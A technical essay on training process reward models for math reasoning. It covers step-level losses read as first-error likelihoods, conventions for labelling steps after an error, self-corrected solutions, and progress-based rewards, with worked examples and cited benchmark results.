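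The formula for step $i$ contains no other step's score and no weight for importance, so steps count differently only if their prediction errors differ. A step that copies out the problem and a step that contains the idea that solves it have the same gradient if both are labeled correct and scored 0.9.

The network scores every step with the same weights, so an update for one step usually changes the scores of others. But the loss has no term that penalizes two scores for being inconsistent with each other.

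For any given prefix, the expected loss is lowest when the score equals the probability that the label is 1. A sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data would therefore get every probability right, and the scores would relate to each other as the true probabilities do, even if the loss treats each step separately. A loss that links the steps can help only because real data and networks are limited, and this argument doesn't settle how much it helps in practice.

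### Are the steps independent?

In October 2024, Li and Li criticized the classifier's loss for treating steps independently and proposed a loss that ranks steps against each other. The criticism has since become common. Xie and colleagues describe most PRMs as independent classifiers that ignore the dependencies between steps, and Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) write in *Linking Process to Outcome* that most PRMs assess each step in isolation.

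A step classifier's input includes the problem and all the earlier steps, so it is wrong to say that it treats steps separately in that respect. Lambert's formula and Duan and colleagues' formula both condition each score on this context, and Li and Li's own definition of a state includes it. In a standard language model, the hidden state at one token can depend on every earlier token, so a step classifier can give step 6 a low score because it contradicts step 2. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) makes the dependence explicit by labeling prefixes instead of steps, on the grounds that steps after an error inherit it and have no well-defined correctness of their own.

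The information behind a score is limited in two ways. First, the score cannot draw on later steps. Li and Li's appendix includes a solution that expands an equation wrongly at step 3 and obtains the roots 7 and 3. At step 5, it finds that neither root satisfies the original equation and concludes that there is no solution. The failed check strongly suggests that the algebra went wrong earlier, but it comes too late to affect the score at step 3.

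The second limit is that the classifier usually has no record of its own earlier verdicts. Gadetsky and colleagues' trained model receives the same marker after every step, whatever score it gave that step. To produce a training signal, however, their method starts with a guess about which step contains the first error, writes a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the guessed step, and measures the probability a language model assigns to those signs. Each sign's probability therefore depends partly on the signs before it.

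So the classifier can take earlier steps into account, and the separation is in the loss.

### The loss as a prediction of the first error

A loss can have a separate term for each step even when the steps depend on each other. The usual loss for training a language model has a separate term for each token, although each token depends on those before it. The terms are separate because the probability of a text is a product of conditional probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

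The same argument applies to a step classifier if the labels stop at the first error. Let $J$ be the position of the first error, with $J = H+1$ if there is none, and let $p_i$ be the probability that step $i$ is correct given that all the earlier steps are. For the first error to fall at step $j$, every earlier step must be correct and step $j$ must be wrong:

$$P(J=j) = (1-p_j)\prod_{i<j}p_i, \qquad P(J=H+1) = \prod_{i=1}^{H}p_i$$

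An annotator who stops at the first error gives steps 1 to $j-1$ the label 1 and step $j$ the label 0. The summed cross-entropy over these labels is

$$-\sum_{i<j}\log p_i - \log(1-p_j) = -\log P(J=j)$$

For a flawless solution, every label is 1, and the cross-entropy terms sum to the negative logarithm of the probability of no error. Suppose instead that the first error is at step 3 and the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Under these scores, the probability of a first error at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.504. Its negative logarithm is 0.685, which is also the sum of the three cross-entropy terms.

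Minimising the summed loss is therefore the same as fitting a probability distribution over the position of the first error. This distribution ties the scores together, because a higher score at step 1 makes a first error at any later step more likely. The gradient for each logit still depends only on its own step, because the distribution is written as a chain of conditional probabilities.

This is the strongest reply to the objection that the loss treats steps as independent, and it closely matches how some PRMs work. Gadetsky and colleagues give the likelihood of the first error as the usual training objective for a PRM. Duan and colleagues train only on steps up to and including the first error. Lightman and colleagues did the same, and they scored a solution by the probability that every step is correct, computed as the product of the step scores.

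Statisticians use the same construction in survival analysis, the study of the time until an event such as death. The hazard is the probability that the event happens in a given period if it hasn't happened before, so here it is $1-p_i$. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) derives the probability of surviving two periods as the product of one minus each period's hazard. *Two-phase analysis and study design for survival models with error-prone exposures* (2020) notes that modelling the hazard through its log-odds gives a likelihood of the same form as in logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

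*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this to language-model agents that can defer or make a claim at each step. The data have one row per step, labelled 0 if the agent defers and 1 if it makes a claim, and the rows end at the first claim. An ordinary logistic regression on these rows estimates the hazard. Swapping 0 and 1 gives the labels of a solution that an annotator checks up to its first error, with 1 for each correct step and 0 for the error.

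Zhang, Shan and colleagues also use survival formulas, but they present their conditional model as a remedy for scoring steps in isolation. The part of their loss that locates the first error and the part for solutions that reach the right answer are both identical to the summed cross-entropy above. Their loss differs only by an extra term, based on the probability that an error occurs anywhere in a failed solution.

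Each score uses only the text up to that step. So even with ideal labels, the product of the scores is exactly the probability of no error only if later steps add no evidence about earlier ones. In the solution with the failed check, later steps clearly do add such evidence.

### Where this reading fails

Many training sets also label the steps after the first error. Li and Li trained their classifier on Math-Shepherd data, in which every step after the first error counts as wrong. This adds a term $-\log(1-p_i)$ to the loss for each of those steps. The likelihood does not include these terms, because a solution can have only one first error.

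They also change the meaning of the scores. If the label is 0 from the first error onwards, the best score for step $i$ is the probability that the entire prefix up to that point is free of errors. This is the definition of correctness in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, with the labels reversed. Multiplying such scores counts the same doubt repeatedly. Suppose a five-step solution has one doubtful step, the second, with an 80% chance of being correct:

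| Labels used in training | Ideal scores for the five steps | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | 1, 0.8, 1, 1, 1 | 0.80 |
| Mark all later steps wrong | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.41 |

With the second kind of label, the last score alone already gives the probability that the solution has no error.

The complaint about missing dependencies is stronger when each label marks whether the whole prefix is free of errors. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, so the labels never return from 0 to 1. A jump in score from 0.3 to 0.8 makes sense only if the new step is strong evidence that the earlier steps were sound. The network can learn this pattern from the labels, but the loss has no term that enforces it.

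Averaging the loss over steps can also cause a problem by giving more weight to steps in shorter solutions. Lambert's formula sums the loss over steps. Li and Li divide by the number of steps, as do Duan and colleagues. If each solution's loss is divided by its own number of steps, a step in a five-step solution counts four times as much as a step in a twenty-step one.

The division can also bias the scores if it uses only the number of labelled steps. Suppose that step 5 is correct in 80% of similar solutions, which then continue to ten labelled steps without an error. In the other 20%, step 5 is wrong and the labels end there. Each wrong example then has a weight of 1/5 and each correct one a weight of 1/10, so the score that minimises the loss is

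$$\frac{0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{10}}{0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{10} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 0.67$$

The classifier would learn a score of 0.67 for a step that is correct 80% of the time. Lambert's example code avoids most of this error by averaging the loss over all the labelled steps in a batch of solutions, which gives every step the same weight.

Rollout labels cause a different problem, because they measure whether rollouts from a step reach the correct answer. A classifier trained on hard labels up to the first 0 predicts the first step from which all the completer's rollouts fail, which may not be the step with the first error.

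With soft labels, the product of the step scores no longer has a useful meaning, because each ideal score is the chance of eventual success, which already allows for mistakes in later steps. If a flawless solution to a hard problem has scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and finally 1, their product is 0.24, even though the finished solution is certainly right.

Li and Li prove that correctness and success coincide in the extreme case where the policy always continues a correct prefix correctly and a wrong prefix wrongly. The chance of success is then 1 after a correct step and 0 after a wrong one, and under those conditions they treat the classifier as a special case of their own approach. They also estimated the chances for a real policy, using 32 rollouts per step from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The average was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones, which is a clear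 separation but well short of 1 and 0.

Finally, the scores have to be accurate as probabilities. Lightman and colleagues found that their large PRM slightly favoured positive labels, and small errors compound over a long solution. If twenty independent steps each have a 95% chance of being correct, there is a 36% chance that all of them are correct, but multiplying twenty scores of 0.97 gives 54%.

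The criticism that the loss treats steps independently therefore applies more strongly to the classifier Li and Li trained than to Lightman and colleagues' PRM, which Li and Li also cite as an example. Their point about the importance of steps applies to both. Even when the loss is a proper likelihood for the position of the first error, it counts a correct step only as one more place where the solution did not fail.

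### A worked equation

Li and Li illustrate their case with a solution by Llama-3-70B-Instruct to the equation $x = \sqrt{11-2x} + 4$, whose only root is 5. The last column of the table shows the first-error formula applied to the classifier's scores.

| Step | What the solution writes | Classifier's score | Implied probability that the first error is here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x-4=\sqrt{11-2x}$ | 0.916 | 0.08 |
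| 2 | $(x-4)^2=(\sqrt{11-2x})^2$ | 0.882 | 0.11 |
| 3 | $x^2-8x+16=11-2x$ | 0.848 | 0.12 |
| 4 | $x^2-8x+5=2x$ | 0.628 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $x^2-10x+5=0$ | 0.584 | 0.18 |
| 6 | $(x-5)(x-1)=0$ | 0.489 | 0.13 |
| 7 | The answers are 5 and 1 | 0.399 | 0.07 |
| None | | | 0.05 |

Step 4 subtracts 11 from both sides but drops a minus sign, since the right-hand side should be $-2x$. Step 5 follows correctly from that wrong line. Step 6 makes a second mistake that undoes the first, because $(x-5)(x-1)$ expands to $x^2-6x+5$, the expression the solution should have reached, rather than the one in step 5. The final answer is wrong because squaring both sides can introduce false roots and the solution never checks for them, which is a third mistake. The root $x=1$ is false, since substituting it into the right-hand side of the original equation gives 7.

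Duan and colleagues describe a common rule that flags the first step scoring below 0.5. Here the rule flags step 6, two steps late. Li and Li point out that the classifier's scores decline smoothly and stay high on wrong steps, whereas their ranking-trained model's score falls from 0.482 to 0.004 at step 4.

The classifier's scores still contain information about where the error is. The score drops by 0.220 at step 4 and by no more than 0.095 at any other step. The implied probability of a first error also peaks at step 4, so choosing the most probable position, as Gadetsky and colleagues do with an untrained language model as the judge, would have given the right answer. The first-error formula doesn't strictly apply to this classifier, because its training data marked every step after the first error as wrong. But if each score is read as the probability that the prefix has no error, the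 drops estimate where the first error falls, and the largest is the one at step 4.

The fixed threshold is the immediate reason for the late flag. The classifier's scores still left much uncertainty, since the formula puts only a quarter of the probability on step 4, and 0.628 is a high score for a plain sign error.

Step 5 is a valid subtraction when read alone, so a classifier that judged steps in isolation should score it highly. But the classifier scores step 5 lower than step 4, which suggests that it is using the earlier steps, as it would have learned to do from its training labels.

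Li and Li also object that the scores fall over the first three steps, which are all correct, because they prove that values should rise as correct steps accumulate. That theorem is about the chance of success under an ideal policy. The probability that a step is correct need not rise, and it may well fall when the algebra becomes harder. Their own model's scores for these steps, 0.424, 0.487 and 0.482, also dip slightly at step 3, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag the first step.

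One example can show that this kind of failure happens, but not how often or why. Noisy labels are another possible cause. The training labels came from rollouts, so the sign error could be labelled correct if a completer made the same lucky mistake at step 6, then checked the roots and got 5. Both models trained on the same data, so label noise alone cannot explain the contrast between them, although one loss may be less sensitive to the noise than the other.

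The ranking-trained model's scores separate correct from incorrect steps less clearly on other solutions to the same equation. In the solution with the failed check, its score falls only from 0.47 to 0.22 at the first error. In a completely correct solution, it gives the last step 0.20. Li and Li do not report the classifier's scores for these solutions. Across their test set, the two models put the steps in the same order in only 29.18% of solutions. This shows that the losses lead to different behaviour, but not which order is better.

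ProcessBench gives broader evidence about finding errors. Duan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier with cross-entropy on labels that stopped at the first error, and it reached an average F1 of 75.0, compared with 56.5 for the PRM800K classifier. They used a strong reasoning model to label the steps and, from more than a million solutions, kept those on which an earlier version of the classifier was uncertain, so the data probably account for much of the difference. Their loss had no term linking one step's score to another's. A classifier can evidently become good at locating errors without such a term, though the result doesn't show whether a linked loss would do better on the same data.

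## What to do with the steps after the first error

After a solution's first false line, calling a later step "correct" can mean either that it follows validly from the line before it or that it is true of the original problem. In one solution of $x = \sqrt{11-2x} + 4$, step 4 drops a minus sign and arrives at $x^2-8x+5=2x$. Step 5 validly subtracts $2x$ from both sides to get $x^2-10x+5=0$, but this is false of the original equation, since substituting the true root, 5, makes the left side −20.

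The factors in step 6, $(x-5)(x-1)$, are those of the correct quadratic, but they do not follow from step 5. An annotator who checks whether each step follows from the previous one would pass step 5 and fail step 6, while one who checks each line against the original equation would do the reverse.

Researchers either stop labelling at the first error, mark every later step wrong, or judge each later step separately. The table applies these conventions to the equation and includes both standards for judging a step separately.

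| Step | Stop at the first error | Mark the rest wrong | Does it follow from the previous line? | Is it true of the original equation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. $x^2-8x+5=2x$ | Wrong | Wrong | No | No |
| 5. $x^2-10x+5=0$ | No label | Wrong | Yes | No |
| 6. $(x-5)(x-1)=0$ | No label | Wrong | No | Yes |
| 7. The answers are 5 and 1 | No label | Wrong | Yes | No, 1 is a false root |

### Stopping, or marking the rest wrong

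Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first error partly to keep their comparison with outcome feedback simple. For a correct solution, both kinds of feedback indicate that every step is right. For a flawed one, an outcome label indicates that there is a mistake somewhere, and step labels up to the first error add only its location. Labels on later steps would have given the PRM a further advantage. They also wanted to limit labeling costs, since annotators can stop reading once they find a mistake.

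A classifier trained this way has seen no prefixes that already contain an error. It still scores every step after the first error, but its training did not determine what those scores should be. It might give step 5 a high score because the subtraction is valid or a low score because the equation is false. These scores do no harm if the only aim is to find the first error.

The convention also produces few negative labels. A ten-step solution that goes wrong at step 7 gives six positive labels and one negative. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that correct labels can outnumber incorrect ones even within failed solutions, as in PRM800K, and cites this imbalance as one reason PRMs give high scores to plausible but wrong steps.

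Marking the later steps wrong, as in the Math-Shepherd data that Li and Li used, would add three more negatives to that ten-step solution. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) followed the same rule with a different source of labels. It used a parser to locate the exact point of the first mistake and labeled every segment of text from there on negative.

*AutoPRM* (2024) applied the rule to human labels. Its annotators looked for the first significant error, which could be a step with incorrect reasoning or one that makes the right solution unreachable unless the solver revises it. Under this definition, a solver can still revise the step, but the rule would mark the revision as incorrect because it comes after the error.

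Under this convention, the classifier learns whether anything has gone wrong so far. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang and colleagues present this as a strength of their model, whose score drops at the first error and stays low. They criticise Li and Li's ranking model because it may give high scores after a fatal error. Zhang and colleagues' examples come from Math-Shepherd's validation set, which is labelled by the same convention, so they can't show that the convention is a good one.

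Labelling every step after the first error "wrong" hides any second, independent error. If step 4 had kept the minus sign, the solution would reach $(x-5)(x-1)=0$ legitimately, but step 7 would still be wrong because the solution never checks for the false root. A classifier should learn to recognise that omission. But in the flawed solution, step 7 is labelled "wrong" whether it keeps both roots or checks them and answers 5, so the label contains no information about the check. Stopping at the first error loses this information too, but it doesn't train the classifier on a label that stays the same whatever the step does.

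The rule also penalises recovery. Suppose step 5 had instead pointed out the dropped sign and written $x^2-6x+5=0$. It would still be labelled "wrong", and training with cross-entropy would lower its score just as it does for the original mistake. A beam search might then compare two continuations of step 4, one that repairs the sign and one that builds on the error, using a classifier whose labels did not train it to score the repair higher.

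Li and Li had doubts about the labels on steps after the first error, and their ranking loss worked better when it ignored the order of the later wrong steps.

### Judging each later step separately

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) gives a more precise way to label later steps. A step's premises are the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. A step is a native error if it contains a mistake of its own, such as a miscalculation. A step is an accumulation error if it is valid but at least one of its premises is wrong. A step is correct only if both it and its premises are sound.

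In the equation, step 4 is a native error, step 5 is an accumulation error, and step 6 is another native error. Step 7 is an accumulation error if step 6 is its only premise, because the roots it gives follow from step 6. It is a native error if the original equation is also a premise, because 1 does not satisfy that equation.

To find these errors, Mukherjee and colleagues have a language model list the premises of each step. The model then checks the step's mathematics in isolation and its logic against only those premises. An algorithm then follows the links between steps to find valid steps that rest on wrong ones. Checking steps against their premises identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately than checking them against all the earlier text.

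When Llama 3.1 70B listed the premises of steps in MATH solutions, it found 97% of the true premises, but about 30% of the steps it listed were not premises. If one of these falsely listed premises is wrong, a sound step is mislabeled as an accumulation error.

A step classifier has only two labels, so its developers must decide whether to label accumulation errors, which follow validly from an earlier mistake, as correct or incorrect. If they are labeled correct, the classifier learns whether each step is valid in itself. It can then detect several separate mistakes, but a high score no longer means that the solution so far is free of errors. If they are labeled incorrect, the labeling resembles marking every step after the first error wrong, except that steps that don't depend on the error are still labeled correct. For example, in a problem about the combined area of two shapes, a mistake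 in the first area would not affect the label for the second area's calculation.

Keeping the judgements separate avoids this choice. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) uses a labelling prompt with one score for whether a step is mathematically valid by itself and another for whether it is consistent with earlier steps and established facts.

### Errors that surface late

All three conventions assume that someone can tell where the first error is. Often the first visible problem is a consequence of an earlier mistake. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses checkers that work forwards, testing whether the problem and the steps accepted so far support the next step. If such a checker misses a mistake, it may accept several steps that follow from the mistake before rejecting a later one.

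Their method, PRO, adds a test in the other direction, checking whether each step is a valid basis for the next. Suppose a checker misses the dropped sign in step 4. It accepts step 5, which follows from step 4, and rejects step 6, which does not follow from step 5. (Step 6 is also where the classifier's score first fell below 0.5.) The added test fails between steps 5 and 6, which makes step 5 suspect, one step before the step the checker rejected.

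That is still one step too late, because step 4 is a good basis for step 5. So in PRO's final stage, a language model reads the whole solution, proposes possible origins of the error, and compares them, partly using rewritten steps. Wang and colleagues report consistent improvements over other verification methods on several kinds of reasoning, including medical questions. They also prove that the added test never delays detection and sometimes makes it earlier, but this follows almost directly from the definitions, since the combined checker keeps all the forward verdicts.

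A step classifier can't run the added test, because its score for a step can't use later text. Marking every step after the first error as wrong may make late detection more likely, because the classifier can reduce its loss on those steps by recognising the consequences of an error, even if it never learns to recognise the error itself.

### Solutions that repair their own mistakes

The choice of convention matters most for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write long solutions and often go back to correct earlier steps. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He et al., 2025) tested three PRMs on two sets of solutions that all ended in the right answer, one with no wrong steps and one with wrong steps that were later corrected. The table shows how often each PRM judged the solutions correct.

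| PRM | No wrong steps | Wrong steps, later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

These drops are failures only if a repaired solution should count as correct. A PRM meant to find the first error correctly flags the second set.

Yang and colleagues take the view that it should, and they label the steps after an error by two rules:

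- **Error propagation.** The earlier steps are wrong, and the current step builds on them without correcting the mistake or trying a new approach. The current step counts as wrong.
- **Error cessation.** The earlier steps are wrong, but the current step corrects the mistake or starts a new approach that is free of errors. The current step counts as correct.

Under the labelling prompt, a step with its own error is also always wrong, and the last step is correct only if its answer matches the reference answer. In the equation, these rules mark steps 4 to 7 wrong, which is the same result as marking everything after the first error wrong. Step 6 gets the right factors through a false factorisation, so it doesn't count as a correction.

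The rules give a different result when a solution does recover. In one of the team's examples, a solution compares the speeds of five runners. Step 5 calculates Briana's speed as 4/2.5 = 0.625, when it should be 1.6. Step 6 ranks the runners by this wrong figure, and steps 7 and 8 recheck the work without correcting the mistake. Step 9 corrects the speed and rightly puts Briana second, and steps 10 and 11 confirm the answer. Under the two rules, steps 5 to 8 are wrong and all the others are correct. Stopping at the first error would leave the last six steps unlabelled, and marking all of them wrong would reject both the correction and the correct final answer.

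Rollouts could wrongly label step 5 as correct, because the model that completes the solution may correct the wrong speed and still reach the right answer. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) criticises rollout labels for the same reason.

Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 as the judge instead. Human reviewers accepted 96.3% of its step judgements, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. They accepted a judgement only if both the label and the stated reason were sound. The reviewers could see those reasons, which may have made them more likely to agree.

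The problems came from the MATH training set and the 1983 to 2023 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The team generated solutions with a Qwen2.5-7B model they had fine-tuned on about 2,000 long solutions, which they had divided into coherent steps. They collected 1.7 million labelled samples and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on them with ordinary cross-entropy. The loss therefore does not prevent a classifier from learning to recognise a repair, provided the labels mark it as correct.

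When selecting from 64 solutions, this PRM picked a correct one for 81.6% of MATH-500 problems, against 77.8% for the next best PRM. On AIME 2024 it tied for first at 26.7%. It was also best at classifying individual steps, with an F1 of 82.8 against 76.8. This F1 combines precision and recall over all steps, while ProcessBench's measure concerns only the first error. The step test favours the new PRM because the test's labels follow the same rules as the PRM's training data.

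The labelling convention does not fully determine how a classifier behaves on long solutions. Two of the rival PRMs were trained on Math-Shepherd data, but they behaved very differently. The one Yang and colleagues trained passed 99.4% of the correct steps, but almost 39% of the steps it passed were wrong. The other, a publicly released model, passed only 37.6% of the correct steps. The base model, the training details or the cut-off may matter as much as the convention.

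The team also compared their labels with rollout labels on the same solutions, which contained nearly a million steps. Running eight rollouts per step took about 23,040 GPU hours. When choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, the PRM trained on o1's labels got 78.6% right and the one trained on rollout labels got 76.0%. With solutions from a Llama model, they got 51.8% and 43.6%. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules for later steps, because the labels also came from different models, and o1 is much stronger than the 7-billion-parameter completer.

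A further experiment isolates the effect of labels after the first error. It compares a model trained on every step with one trained only on steps up to the first error, and with another trained the same way but on enough additional solutions to match the first model's number of labels.

| Training labels | MATH-500, best of 8 | MATH-500, best of 64 | AIME 2024, best of 8 | AIME 2024, best of 64 |
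|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the first error | 76.4% | 78.0% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Up to the first error, with extra solutions | 77.0% | 79.2% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| Every step | 78.6% | 79.2% | 16.7% | 23.3% |

When trained on the same solutions, PRMs with labels for every step score 1 or 2 points higher on MATH-500 than those with labels only up to the first error. Giving first-error training more solutions closes most of that gap and puts it slightly ahead at 16 and 32 samples. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gaps there amount to one or two problems. Labelling the later steps clearly yields more training data per solution, but there is much less evidence that learning about repairs in particular makes a PRM better at choosing answers.

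The PRM's advantage over the average of its rivals grows with the length of the solutions. It is 0.4 points on GSM8K, where solutions average 7 steps; 6.0 points on MATH-500, where they average 13; and 8.0 points on AIME 2024, where they average 26. Longer solutions also contain more words such as "reconsider". The advantage should grow in this way if repairs matter, but the problems also get harder, and the AIME figure rests on very few problems.

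### How errors and repairs play out in long reasoning

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test, using 1,236 solutions from three reasoning models in programming, science and general reasoning as well as mathematics. GPT-4 divided the solutions into sections, and human annotators marked every section that contained an error, not just the first. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which did best on repaired solutions in Yang and colleagues' test, found 30.3% of the faulty sections, with an F1 of 29.2. The best model in the comparison, GPT-4 Turbo prompted to act as a critic, had an F1 of only 40.8.

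The PRM had to work outside mathematics and on sections longer than its usual steps, but its F1 on the mathematics problems alone was hardly better, at 29.6. These are early-2025 models, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best current critics perform.

He and colleagues also found that about 68% of the models' reflections did not lead to the right answer. A classifier therefore can't treat "wait, let me check" as a sign of recovery. In the runners example, steps 7 and 8 were both rechecks and deserved their negative labels.

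*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to errors in 1,260 solutions and arguments from five models. It uses language models to label the steps and link each one to the earlier steps it draws on. In the three reasoning models, 79.6% of wrong steps had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. Another 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still right, and 14.4% led to a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why finding errors does not translate directly into better answers.

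The share of unused errors may be overestimated, because a missing link makes an error look unused and the automatic links were far from perfect. Their F1 was 0.65 against human annotations made from scratch and 0.87 against human corrections of the automatic output. Even so, the result suggests that rejecting a long solution at its first wrong step would discard many good answers.

Lee and colleagues also looked at explicit corrections made partway through a solution. The original statements were right 64% of the time and their replacements 84%. The replacements were also more likely to contribute to a correct final answer (20% against 5%). These results are more favourable to self-correction than those of He and colleagues, but they cover only cases where the model changed something, whereas He and colleagues counted every reflection.

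A false line can be a valid step in a proof by contradiction, which starts from an assumption that the writer expects to refute. Lee and colleagues found 161 instances of this pattern. A labeller who treats the assumption as the first error and marks every later step wrong would reject the entire proof.

### When the first error is enough

Most of these complications disappear for a finished proof. One invalid step means the proof does not establish its conclusion, so a checker can stop there. Lightman and colleagues observe that, when a problem has no easily checked final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct is the same task as finding its first mistake. They expected more complex domains to lack such answers. Gadetsky and colleagues also define their labels by the first error, because the correctness of later steps may be ambiguous. Labelling those steps would cost more and, on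 lines like steps 5 and 6 of the equation, would invite disagreement that doesn't affect the verdict.

Treating the first error as decisive assumes that every line is part of the proof. A reasoning model's output also contains lines that the model has withdrawn, and an error in one of those does not invalidate the final argument. *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, which treats any solution with a wrong step as wrong, restricts its main analysis to reasoning without self-correction and covers backtracking in an appendix. If the model writes a separate final proof without the withdrawn lines, the first error in that proof is decisive. Otherwise the checker must work out which lines the model still relies on, and step scores do not show this.

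The first error is also useful during training, where *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) uses it to decide which steps to penalise. During search, however, the solution is unfinished and the policy may still recover from a mistake, so the PRM has to distinguish a step that repairs the mistake from one that builds on it. Labels that end at the first error contain no examples of either.

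## Correct steps that matter and correct steps that do not

In a solution without errors, every line gets the same label, even if only one or two of the lines did the work. Lightman and colleagues print two attempts at a MATH problem that their policy solved only 4.5% of the time: factor $x^8+3x^4-4$ completely over the integers, then add up the values of the factors at $x=1$. One attempt opens by remarking that factoring a polynomial over the integers can be tricky. Both attempts substitute a new variable for a power of $x$ and reach $(x^4+4)(x^4-1)$. The first then treats $x^4+4$ as a difference of squares, which it isn't, and fails. The second recalls the Sophie Germain identity,

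$$a^4+4b^4=(a^2+2b^2+2ab)(a^2+2b^2-2ab),$$

gets $(x^2+2x+2)(x^2-2x+2)$, and goes on to the right answer, 10.

The opening remark and the identity contain no errors, so a binary scheme labels both "correct". But the remark probably doesn't change the chance of success, while the identity raises it a great deal. The substitution is useful too, but both attempts include it, so it can't explain why only one succeeded.

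### Labels that recorded progress

PRM800K's annotators separated correct steps that matter from correct steps that do not, since only a positive step had to make progress. In the first phase of labelling, each solution continued from a random positive step, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. Lightman and colleagues report that many solutions got stuck in "endless sequences" of neutral steps. A PRM that only detects errors would score every step in such a sequence highly.

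The PRM's final result of 78.2% on MATH counted neutral steps as correct. Counting them as incorrect gave 77.4%, a difference of four problems out of 500. Scoring each solution by its lowest step score instead of the product of its step scores reversed the order, with 77.6% when neutral steps counted as correct and 77.8% when they counted as incorrect.

This is weak evidence that progress doesn't matter. Best-of-N compares finished solutions, where a neutral step does no harm if the answer is right. Progress should matter more when a PRM is used to choose between unfinished prefixes or to reward a policy during training, and Lightman and colleagues tested neither use.

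Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also tried to keep the distinction in *VersaPRM*, a PRM for 14 subjects from law to physics. They had a language model label steps as GOOD, OK or BAD. A GOOD step is correct, easy to verify and a sensible move. An OK step, such as one that restates earlier information, is correct but redundant or makes only partial progress. A BAD step contains an error, is hard to verify or leads to a dead end.

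However, the prompt asked the model to return only the position of the first BAD step, so the training data doesn't distinguish GOOD from OK. About 90% of the 487,380 labelled steps have the label 1. The BAD category also includes both miscalculations and valid steps towards a dead end. Binary correctness remains a standard way to define a PRM in 2026. Gadetsky and colleagues use it, but note that other researchers define a PRM as a predictor of eventual success.

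### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues propose rewarding a step for its advantage, the change it makes to the chance of success, rather than for its correctness. In their view, step scores exist to help a policy find right answers, and a policy may need simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find them.

They argue partly against PRMs that score steps by Q-value, which is the value of the prefix plus the step's advantage. In a beam search, a bad step from a promising prefix can therefore outrank a good step from a weaker prefix. In their example, ranking by Q-value keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 over one that raises it by 0.20, and drops the weaker prefix from the search.

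They don't rank by advantage alone, since that would ignore how promising the prefix is. Their training objective adds a bonus for progress to the usual reward for a right answer:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R] + \alpha \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\big[A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

Here $R$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The symbol $\mu$ stands for a second policy, the prover, whose chance of success defines progress. The gradient of this objective treats each step as if its reward were

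$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

and Setlur and colleagues use the same sum to rank steps in beam search. Suppose that the two steps in the example end at Q-values of 0.55 and 0.50, and that the prover agrees with the policy about their advantages. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the combined scores are 0.525 and 0.60, so the step that makes progress now wins. The order flips at $\alpha = 0.2$.

Each step gets credit for its own advantage but not for those of later steps, and this restriction is essential. The value after one step is the value before the next, so the advantages from a prefix $s$ to the end of the solution sum to $R - V^{\mu}(s)$. A step credited with the whole sum would get the outcome reward again, minus a constant.

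### Why a different policy has to measure progress

The obvious prover is the policy itself. But setting $\mu=\pi$ turns the combined reward into

$$(1+\alpha)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \alpha V^{\pi}(s).$$

The second term is the same for every step the policy could take from $s$, so subtracting it doesn't change the expected gradient. That leaves only the ordinary outcome reward, scaled up. With exact values and unlimited samples, a policy therefore learns nothing extra from its own advantages.

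A very strong prover is no better. It succeeds from almost any prefix, so it gives an advantage near zero to a key idea, a restatement of the question and a repairable mistake alike. A very weak prover fails from almost any prefix, with the same result. Setlur and colleagues suggest something in between: a best-of-K prover, which draws K completions from the policy and succeeds if any of them is right. Its Q-value follows from the policy's own:

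$$Q^{\text{BoK}}(s,a) = 1-\big(1-Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big)^K$$

The table applies this formula to a better and a worse step from the same prefix. On the easier problem, the policy succeeds 30% of the time after the better step and 10% after the worse one. On the harder problem, the rates are 3% and 1%.

| Prover | Gap between the steps, easier problem | Gap between the steps, harder problem |
|---|---|---|
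| The policy itself (K = 1) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Best of 4 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Best of 32 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

With the best-of-32 prover, the difference almost disappears on the easier problem and is clearest on the harder one, so no single K suits every problem.

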